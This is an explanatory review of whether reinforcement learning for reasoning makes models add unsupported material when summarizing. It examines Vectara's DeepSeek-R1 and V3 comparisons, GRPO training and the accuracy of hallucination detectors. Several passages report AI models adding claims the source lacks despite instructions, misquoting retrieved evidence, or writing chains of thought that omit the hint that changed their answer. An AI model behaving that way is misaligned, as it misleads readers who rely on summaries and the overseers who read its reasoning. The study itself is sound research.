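# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning erode faithfulness to source documents?

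## Faithfulness to a source and training on checkable answers

A language model's output is faithful when every claim in it has support in the source document, the text a user gives the model to summarize or answer from. People rely on this when they ask a model to condense a report, a contract or a page of search results. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained many of their models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. These models, called reasoning models, work towards an answer by first writing a long text called a chain of thought. Concern that this training harms faithfulness became prominent in early 2025, when the software company Vectara found that, in summaries of the same articles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added more unsupported material than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base.

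### One article, three summaries

A BBC news story that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used as an example shows what is at stake. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, has won his party's nomination for mayor of London, with 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. The current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year after two terms. The year of the election appears nowhere in the article. Now take three possible summaries:

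| Summary | Support in the article | True in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London. | Yes | Yes |
| Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London in 2016. | Not for the year | Yes |
| Zac Goldsmith has won the London mayoral election. | No, he is still a candidate | No |

The summary without a year is faithful. Adding "2016" makes it unfaithful, because the year is an unsupported addition, a claim that the source document neither states nor implies. The addition is also benign, because the election did take place in 2016 and most readers would accept or even welcome the year. The claim that Goldsmith has already won is a contradiction, because it cannot be true if the article is.

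Factuality is a separate property. It means agreement with the world, whatever the source document contains, and a summary can be factual without being faithful or faithful without being factual. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of human-labeled summaries, illustrates this with a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful, because it contradicts the passage, while one that repeats the passage's mistake is faithful but false.

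None of the errors in the table is far-fetched. The journalist's one-sentence summary of the Goldsmith story contained "2016", and so did the output of one of the models Maynez and colleagues examined. An older system generated a summary in which a "Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor.

Older work calls such errors intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. As Maynez and colleagues define them, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. By that definition, "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination, but a factual one. Bao and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for additions that are also untrue and call true ones "benign", so counts of extrinsic hallucinations in the two works measure different things.

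Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether benign additions count as errors. They favored tolerating them, since a good sports report, for instance, draws on background knowledge of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions could improve a summary. In 2020 the question had little practical importance, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had people check were wrong. But the models with the most pretraining had the highest share of true ones, and that share has probably grown as models have come to store more knowledge.

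The boundary is also hard to draw. The annotators of *FaithBench*, most of them specialists in the field, labeled some passages "questionable" because the judgment depends on who makes it. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 when they only had to separate unwanted hallucinations from acceptable text, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

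Many papers on reasoning models use "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Applied to a reasoning model, this becomes chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

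A typical test uses no source document. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, then had a second model check the chain of thought for an acknowledgment that the professor's opinion caused the switch. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 59% of these cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 7%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

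DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought is therefore more faithful to its reasoning than DeepSeek-V3's, but Vectara's evidence suggests that its summaries are less faithful to their sources. These findings are compatible. Suppose a model summarizing the Goldsmith article writes in its chain of thought that the election must be the one in 2016 and that readers would find the year useful, then includes the year in its summary. The chain of thought may accurately record how the model came to add "2016", but the summary is still unfaithful because the article doesn't give the year.

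The confusion is common enough that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) devotes a passage to it. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers hallucination and chain-of-thought faithfulness under separate headings. It reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a finding that their chains of thought are more faithful than those of non-reasoning models, which would be contradictory if the two were the same property.

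Two recent works report results that could easily be mistaken for evidence about faithfulness to source documents. In one of them, *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) report that adding reinforcement learning on top of imitation training can reduce "reasoning faithfulness". They measure whether a model's reasoning and answer take a consistent position and whether planting a flawed argument in the reasoning changes the outcome.

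*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness to a source in the reasoning text. Its "CoT Faith" score is the share of cases in which the given passage supports every sentence of the chain of thought. When a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about news articles, its CoT Faith was 6%, while 67.4% of its final answers were faithful. Nie and colleagues note that the 6% figure overstates the problem, because some of the unsupported sentences are only transitions, and no article would support a remark like "let me check that again." Someone who reads only the answer also never sees the unsupported sentences.

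### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an output. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple checking function that gives an output a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise.

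In the general form that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, each round of training begins when the training program draws a question and has the model write several candidate solutions. The checker marks each as correct or incorrect, and an update to the model's parameters then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that had no imitation training, was trained on 32 questions per step with 16 outputs per question. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer, written in a fixed format such as a box, with the known solution. For programming, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight covered format, mainly whether the reasoning was between the right tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

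How strongly each output counts depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores every output against the others for the same question. If the G outputs in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of 16 outputs are correct and each of those earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one output is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. When all 16 are correct, or none is, the differences from the mean are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026), a later variant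 of the method, sets a minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

The standard form of GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This matters a great deal for faithfulness, because a stray remark in a proof gets the same credit as the decisive step.

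Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token, so the model learns from the whole text and not just its last line. Examples that stay within their sources can teach the model to do the same. But the BBC introductions on which Maynez and colleagues trained their summarizers often contained true information missing from the articles, and training on such examples teaches a model to go beyond the document. Unsupported additions therefore predate RLVR, and imitation alone can produce them.

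Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a stronger model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which learned to reason at length by imitating R1's outputs. A distilled model may therefore behave like a reasoning model without having gone through reinforcement learning itself, which makes it harder to trace its faults to the reward.

The full DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with a mixture of methods. *DeepSeek-R1* describes supervised fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples (a "cold start"), then reinforcement learning, then supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and general material, and finally a second round of reinforcement learning. The last 400 steps of that round added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored the usefulness and relevance of the final response, which could conceivably favor a summary with a little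 welcome background. Hu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models, so the difficulty is not unique to DeepSeek.

### The suspicion and its missing step

The case against RLVR starts from its outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) illustrate the problem in *MedAgent-R1* with a medical system that looks up evidence before it answers. Such a system might recommend the right heart drug but justify it with a 38% reduction in cardiac events, when the trial it retrieved showed 14%. The output would still earn the full reward because the recommendation is correct. Nie and colleagues likewise argue that a correct answer can reinforce the unsupported steps before it.

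This shows only that the reward does not penalize unsupported text; the reward does not favor it either. Suppose that a model trained with GRPO generates 16 answers to the question of who won the Conservative nomination, and half of them also mention 2016. The checker compares only the name. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if the year appears as often in correct outputs as in incorrect ones, the updates cancel on average and the model keeps mentioning it about as often as before. Training strengthens the habit if it tends to accompany correct answers, even when it contributes nothing to them, and weakens it if it tends to accompany mistakes.

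The suspicion therefore needs a further premise about which behaviour tends to accompany success. Chen and colleagues supply one: answering from memory and attaching a plausible citation afterwards takes less effort than working through the evidence and is often just as accurate. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more general premise, that sparse outcome rewards encourage over-confidence. But training could also improve faithfulness. When the answer can only come from the document, a model that misreads it or substitutes its own beliefs loses reward, which encourages careful reading. Most RLVR uses mathematics and code problems with no source document, so any effect on summaries is a side effect whose direction can't be inferred from the reward.

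Existing research on hallucination does not settle whether reinforcement learning for reasoning erodes faithfulness to source documents. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR reduced hallucination and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it, even after supervised fine-tuning. Judging by the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list for these two studies, such as SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, the studies mostly tested factuality, meaning whether models state true facts.

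Whether RLVR increases unsupported text is thus an empirical question, or rather three questions that call for different evidence:

1. Is there a difference? Reasoning models and ordinary models have to work from the same documents, and the detector (any automatic method that decides whether a source supports an output) has to be good enough to notice the additions.
2. Does reinforcement learning cause it? DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in their fine-tuning data and reward models as well as in RLVR, so a gap between them cannot identify the cause. A comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning, with everything else held fixed, comes much closer.
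3. Does it matter to a reader? A rate that counts "2016" and "has won the election" as one error each cannot tell. Somebody has to sort the additions into benign and harmful ones, and the answer may well differ between a reader of sports news and a doctor checking a trial result.

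## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarizing the same articles

Vectara compared the two models in a blog post, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. The company sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, and it runs a public leaderboard of how often language models add unsupported material when they summarize.

For its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara gives each model short documents, usually news stories from CNN or the Daily Mail, and asks for concise summaries that stick to the text. HHEM, a small detector that Vectara trained for this purpose, compares each summary with its document and returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. The rates in the August 2025 edition are based on 831 documents. Vectara sent out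 1,000 but excluded the rest because content restrictions stopped at least one model from summarizing each of them.

Vectara also tried judge models, which are general language models prompted to decide whether a document supports a summary. It followed a method from Google's FACTS project and reported results for three pairs of judges.

| Detector | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
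| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.4 |

R1 has the higher hallucination rate in every row, not only by Vectara's own detector, HHEM, but the size of the gap depends on the detector. The gap is 10.4 percentage points by HHEM (about 119 hallucinated summaries against 32, if the rates apply to all 831 documents) and between 1.1 and 1.4 points by the judge models. Summary length can't explain the difference, because R1's summaries were shorter on average (77 words against 88).

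The median HHEM scores Vectara published are close, 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so a typical summary from either model was well supported. The means are further apart, at 0.82 and 0.92, because R1 had more very low scores. Vectara guessed that R1 writes many summaries on the borderline of hallucination. But R1's standard deviation of 0.23 is hard to get from scores just under 0.5, so HHEM probably scored a good number of these summaries far lower. V3's statistics are slightly inconsistent with each other. With a mean of 0.92 and 3.9% of scores below 0.5, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.08, but Vectara gives it as 0.06.

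### Three other pairs of models

If training for reasoning were the cause, other companies' reasoning models should show the same pattern. A second post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, lists the HHEM rates for R1 and V3 next to those for pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The average summary lengths come from the leaderboard.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | HHEM rates | Average length in words |
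|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% and 14.3% | 88 and 77 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% and 2.4% | 78 and 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 1.3% and 1.8% | 60 and 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% and 16.1% | 68 and 202 |

The reasoning model does worse in all four pairs, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On 831 documents, OpenAI's reasoning model had about 20 flagged summaries against 12 for its counterpart, and Google's had about 15 against 11. Chance could explain differences that small. The gap between the two Qwen models is as striking as DeepSeek's, but QwQ's summaries were three times as long as its counterpart's, and longer summaries contain more claims that can lack support.

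Vectara also ran the judge models on the OpenAI pair, and their results contradict HHEM's. All three pairs of judges gave o1 a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o (1.00% against 1.49%, 0.90% against 1.39%, and 1.39% against 1.89%). GPT-4o was a judge in two of the pairs, but the pair without it gave the same order. Perhaps o1 adds true details that HHEM flags and the judges don't, or HHEM wrongly flags some of o1's summaries. It's impossible to tell which from the rates alone. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general are less faithful.

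### Giving V3 the reasoning text of R1

The extra material might come from R1's chain of thought, if the model recalls a fact there and carries it into the summary. To test this, Vectara inserted R1's chain of thought for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it in writing a concise summary. In a separate run, it added only "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, so that V3 did its own reasoning.

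| Set-up | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with R1's chain of thought | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

With R1's reasoning text, V3's hallucination rate fell by roughly five summaries in 831 rather than rising towards 14.3%. That change is too small to count as an improvement, but it shows that the reasoning text isn't enough on its own to cause the extra hallucinations. V3's own reasoning cut the rate by more than half, so writing out reasoning before a summary doesn't generally make a model less faithful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored about the same on the leaderboard without its thinking mode (4.4%) and with it (4.5%).

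Vectara concluded from these results that reasoning does not seem to be the main cause of R1's hallucinations. This is fair if "reasoning" means the chain of thought that R1 writes. But the word can also mean the training that turned the base model into R1, and the experiment did not test that, because V3 kept its own weights throughout. Suppose that R1's chain of thought for an article about a television show mentions that the show is South Korean, which the article does not say. Given the same chain of thought, V3 might leave this detail out because the prompt asks for a summary of the passage only, while R1 includes it. The difference would then come from how training changed R1's weights.

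The habit could also require both R1's weights and R1's chain of thought, in which case the transplant would give the same result. Having R1 write its summaries with its chain of thought removed or replaced with V3's would help test this, but Vectara reported no such experiment.

### What people found in 50 pairs of summaries

Hallucination rates don't show what kind of material R1 added. Vectara therefore randomly sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five annotators read both summaries of each article and sorted the hallucinations into the categories of *FaithBench*, which separate benign additions from other errors.

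| Summaries out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| of which benign | 33 | 7 | 26 |
| of which not benign | 13 | 12 | 1 |

R1's excess is almost wholly benign. On the errors that a reader would mind, the two models are practically level.

Vectara's main example of a benign addition comes from an article that consisted of a title, "Weekly Idol", and one sentence naming the show's two hosts. R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the text. In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated and added "COVID-19" to a passage that gave worldwide case counts as of 14 March without naming the disease. Vectara suggests that R1 is "overhelping", or adding what seems relevant even when instructed to stick to the source. These passages are all fragments that lack the context of a normal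 article. A full news story on the pandemic would name the disease, so naming it in a summary would be faithful. The size of R1's excess may therefore depend partly on the choice of documents.

Another of Vectara's examples is harder to accept as benign. The passage reports that police found plants in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse near Ashbourne and arrested a man in his late 40s. R1 wrote that police had discovered an elaborate cannabis grow house. Vectara counts "cannabis" as correct, and arguably it adds little, since "grow house" usually refers to cannabis. But R1 most likely inferred the word from that phrase. A model can learn the nationality of a television show in training because it is public knowledge, which is not true of what police found in one warehouse on one Saturday morning.

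The inference happened to be right, but if the plants had been something else, the summary would have linked an arrested man to a drug offence that the passage never mentions. Someone who has only the summary can't tell an inference from a reported fact. A casual reader might not care, but a lawyer or newspaper editor should, even when the inference is correct. The 33 benign hallucinations probably include some that a more cautious reader would not call benign.

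The counts also can't serve as overall rates, because Vectara chose only articles where HHEM flagged one model's summary and cleared the other's. HHEM flagged about 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's. If no article had both summaries flagged, R1's was the flagged one in 119 of 151 articles, or 79%, and any overlap would raise that share. The sample therefore consists mainly of R1 summaries that HHEM had already flagged, paired with V3 summaries it had cleared, so a large difference between the models was likely from the start. These articles make up less than a fifth of the test, and nobody annotated the rest. Vectara concedes that its method may have inflated the benign share of R1's hallucinations, which was 71.7%, compared with 36.8% for V3.

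### The same pairs as a test of the detectors

Vectara compared HHEM with three versions of a judge model by measuring the share of summaries on which each detector agreed with the annotators' labels.

| Detector | R1 summaries | V3 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Judge with a plain question | 14% | 63% |
| Judge told to think step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Judge told to go sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |

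A judge that accepted every summary as faithful would have scored 8% on R1's summaries and 62% on V3's. The plain and step-by-step judges scored little higher on R1's, so they missed most of its hallucinations. The step-by-step judge used the FACTS prompt, the same method as Vectara's first comparison. This probably explains much of the disagreement over the size of the gap, because most of what R1 added was benign and judges with this prompt tend to accept benign additions.

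The table makes HHEM look better than it is, though. A detector that flagged every summary would have agreed with the annotators on 92% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM. The articles were also selected using HHEM's own results, so a hallucination it missed in both summaries of an article could not lower its measured accuracy.

The published percentages also allow a partial reconstruction of what HHEM missed. If 88% means 44 of 50 summaries and 70% means 35 of 50, HHEM must have flagged R1's summary in 40 to 46 of the pairs and cleared 12 to 15 of the 19 V3 summaries in which the annotators found a hallucination. About three in ten of the V3 summaries that HHEM cleared therefore contained a hallucination, according to the annotators. In the full test, at least 87 articles (119 minus 32) had a flagged R1 summary and a cleared V3 one. At the same rate, those articles alone would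 add about 26 hallucinated V3 summaries to the 32 that HHEM caught, so V3's true rate is probably well above 3.9%. HHEM missed some of R1's hallucinations too, so the true ratio between the models could be quite different from 3.7.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. Its post recommends HHEM-2.1, one of its own products, over judge models, then invites readers to sign up for a free trial of the company's platform. A detector that catches benign additions is worth more to customers who believe such additions matter. Results from three other companies' judge models also suggest that R1 adds more than V3, so Vectara's interest is no reason to doubt that finding. It is a reason, though, to want someone else to repeat the annotation on pairs chosen without HHEM.

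### How DeepSeek trained the two models

Even a perfectly measured gap between R1 and V3 would not isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models start from the same base, V3-Base, but differ in much of their later training. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's own paper, gives test scores for the intermediate versions of R1, named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The useful tests here are AIME; ArenaHard, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests; and DROP, in which the model answers questions about a given passage.

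| Version | What DeepSeek had just done | AIME | ArenaHard | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Cold start: fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 73.2 | 91.1 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 | 88.7 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning, with preference rewards in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8 | 92.3 | 92.2 |

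For the cold start, DeepSeek generated solutions with R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. The next stage was the closest to pure RLVR, though it also rewarded keeping the chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek then sampled new solutions from the resulting model and again kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks.

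*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, reports that fine-tuning on these 800,000 examples started again from V3-Base, not from Dev2. R1 therefore did not inherit the weights from the first round of reinforcement learning, which influenced it only through the text that Dev2 wrote. This makes R1 partly a product of distillation.

Two features of this process could have taught R1 to overhelp even without checkable rewards. First, for some of the general examples, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, and the guidelines asked for reasoning that starts from the user's situation and real needs, including unstated ones. A model that imitates thousands of such examples may well learn to add details that readers might want, such as where the show comes from in a note on "Weekly Idol".

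The other is the reward for helpfulness in the final stage. DeepSeek trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. For the comparisons, DeepSeek prompted V3 to look for important missing information that would be beneficial to include, which favors answers with useful background. It also prompted V3 to value relevance and concision, which discourages unnecessary additions. Still, the final stage changed general answers much more than mathematical ones. The ArenaHard score rose by almost 17 points and the AIME score by less than 2.

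The DROP scores give no sign that reinforcement learning damaged R1's ability to read a passage, since they rose in both rounds of it and fell only after the large round of fine-tuning. But DROP checks a short answer, so it would not detect an extra adjective in a summary. Comparing summaries from Dev1 and Dev2 would be a much better test, because the first round of reinforcement learning separates those two versions. DeepSeek's paper reports no measurements of faithfulness for either.

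Another reason V3 is a poor control is that it went through RLVR itself. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The rewards came from fixed rules for checkable questions and from a reward model for the rest. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek drew on an early internal version of R1. Its solutions were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to produce more concise ones. V3 and R1 therefore each learned partly from the other. Vectara compared a model that has a long chain of thought with one whose developers deliberately kept its answers short, and both have had some reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

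### The revision of May 2025

DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. The model card mentions a reduced hallucination rate but gives no figure. In a longer note on WeChat, DeepSeek put the reduction at about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarizing, GDN Online reported. Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* also lists reading comprehension. Neither report explains how DeepSeek measured the change.

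Vectara's numbers match the claim closely. On its August 2025 leaderboard, R1-0528 had a hallucination rate of 7.7%, which is 46% lower than the original R1's 14.3%, although the new model's summaries were almost twice as long. The revised V3, V3-0324, had a rate of 8.0%, about double that of the first V3. Together, these two changes closed the gap of more than ten points that HHEM had measured between DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary one.

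R1-0528 also reasons at greater length than the first R1. DeepSeek's model card gives an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000, and an accuracy of 87.5%, up from 70%. A single update can evidently make a model better at mathematics, lengthen its chains of thought and reduce hallucination in its summaries. This counts against the idea that R1's high hallucination rate was an unavoidable consequence of its reasoning ability. It doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original cause, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the company changed. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed. DeepSeek may have added examples of faithful summaries, changed the helpfulness reward or done something else.

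In May 2026, almost a year after the R1 update, Digital Today's *DeepSeek R1 hallucination rate quadruples versus V3 after stronger reasoning* still reported the original rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 as news and called R1 DeepSeek's latest reasoning model.

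## Whether automatic detectors catch unsupported additions

Vectara's detectors gave different estimates of how much more DeepSeek-R1 adds than DeepSeek-V3, probably because some catch more benign additions than others. Researchers can check this by having people label a set of outputs and comparing each detector's results with the labels.

### How the detectors work

HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck are classifiers built specifically to score how well a source document supports a summary. A summary that scores above a set threshold counts as supported. Such classifiers grew out of research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

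Human-labeled hallucinations are scarce, so developers of detectors have looked for other training data. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that developers trained AlignScore on several existing tasks that involve comparing the meaning of two texts, and MiniCheck on hallucinated examples that GPT-4 wrote. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents that a search has found.) Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential. The open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters, so running it on thousands of summaries takes little compute.

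A model can act as a judge without special training. The developer gives it each document and summary in a fixed prompt that asks whether the document supports the summary. For its FACTS benchmark, Google DeepMind (2024) compared prompt templates on a held-out test set and checked how well the judges agreed with human raters. It used three judges from different companies because a model may rate outputs from its own family too highly.

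The prompt's wording matters for benign additions. A prompt to check a summary for hallucinations, without defining them, leaves it unclear whether a true but unsupported detail counts. Defining a hallucination as anything the article does not support makes it clear that such a detail does count.

Either kind of detector can assess a summary as a whole or claim by claim. "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London in 2016" makes two claims, that he will run and that the election is in 2016. If the year is unsupported, it is easier to catch when checked separately than in a summary that is otherwise correct. But each extra verdict adds another chance of a false alarm. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judge models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest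 on up to 29%. If a judge wrongly flagged one faithful sentence in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 41% of entirely faithful five-sentence summaries.

In Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, the judge model assesses a new summary using a prompt that includes other models' summaries of the same article. People have already marked the hallucinations in those summaries, labeled how serious they are and linked them to the relevant parts of the source.

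Tamber and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The story describes the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by the model Grok-3 left out "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged the change. It also flagged the summary's claim that there were no casualties or leaks in an earlier explosion, because the article says only that none were reported. FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it suits a fixed benchmark but can't check a summary of a new document.

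### FaithBench, a test made of hard cases

*FaithBench*, the set of human-labeled summaries mentioned earlier, consists of 75 passages from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several small open models, but no reasoning model. Two or three annotators per summary marked every span they suspected and gave it a label. These examples are based on some that Bao and colleagues use to define the labels:

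| Label | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. |
| Questionable | A train arrived 2 hours and 45 minutes late. | A train arrived nearly 3 hours late. |
| Benign | Tesla's Model S is sold for $79k. | Model S is made by Tesla. |

A summary with no marked spans is labeled "consistent", and any other summary gets the most serious label among its spans. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0, the level expected from chance, because even experienced annotators miss hallucinations that others find.

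Tamber and colleagues used these labels to compare detectors. Following the majority of annotators, they counted 396 summaries as unwanted, 67 as questionable, 84 as benign and 203 as consistent. They scored the detectors only on the unwanted and consistent summaries, so benign additions did not affect the results. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy and the share of each group it flagged. For all but FaithJudge, these shares are estimates based on the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 is another measure of accuracy).

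| Detector, judging whole summaries | Balanced accuracy | Unwanted summaries flagged | Consistent summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 50.3% | about 1% | under 1% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | about 8% | about 2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 55.7% | about 31% | about 19% |
| o3-mini-high, FACTS prompt | 68.8% | about 44% | about 6% |
| o3-mini-high, FaithJudge | 84.0% | 81% | 13% |

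HHEM scored close to chance because it accepted almost every summary. Bao and colleagues found that this was the usual failure. For nine of the 13 detectors whose errors they analyzed, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims, HHEM's balanced accuracy rose to 66.7%. Several of these researchers work for Vectara, which develops HHEM, so they had little commercial reason to make it look weak.

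The way Bao and colleagues chose the passages also pushes the scores towards 50%. They ran five detectors, including HHEM and a GPT-4o judge, and looked for passages on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When five detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question about a summary, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is at most 80%, or 60% if they split three to two. Detectors that weren't used in the selection also score lower, since they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

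*FaithBench* understates how well detectors do on ordinary summaries because it was filtered for hard cases. A detector that is right about 800 easy summaries and guesses on 200 hard ones will get about 90% of the 1,000 right, but only about 50% on a test made of the hard ones alone. On AggreFact, a collection of summaries by older systems that was not filtered this way, the first four detectors in the table scored between 73% and 82%. *FaithBench* is still informative about subtle errors, which matter more as models stop making obvious ones.

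FaithJudge's lead over the FACTS prompt comes from the human annotations, since the judge model is the same. The annotations also raised GPT-4o's score from 65.9% to 79.5%. But the 84.0% covers only unwanted and consistent summaries. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, or 40%, which is half its rate for unwanted ones. When sorting summaries into three categories, it labeled only 10 of the 84 as benign, 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. FaithJudge's hallucination rate therefore includes most of the unwanted hallucinations and less than half of the benign ones, and FaithJudge can't reliably separate the two.

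The judge's examples could also limit how well it works on reasoning models. The examples come from ten ordinary models, so their annotations may not help the judge catch a detail that a reasoning model adds but none of the ten did.

### Question answering, data-to-text and missing labels

Annotators for *RAGTruth* (2024) marked unsupported words in three kinds of model-written text: answers to questions about search results, summaries of news stories, and short overviews of businesses based on structured Yelp records (a task called data-to-text). The texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B. Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini-high as a judge on up to 150 of the sources per task.

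| Task | Balanced accuracy, FACTS prompt | Balanced accuracy, FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Data-to-text | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| Summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |

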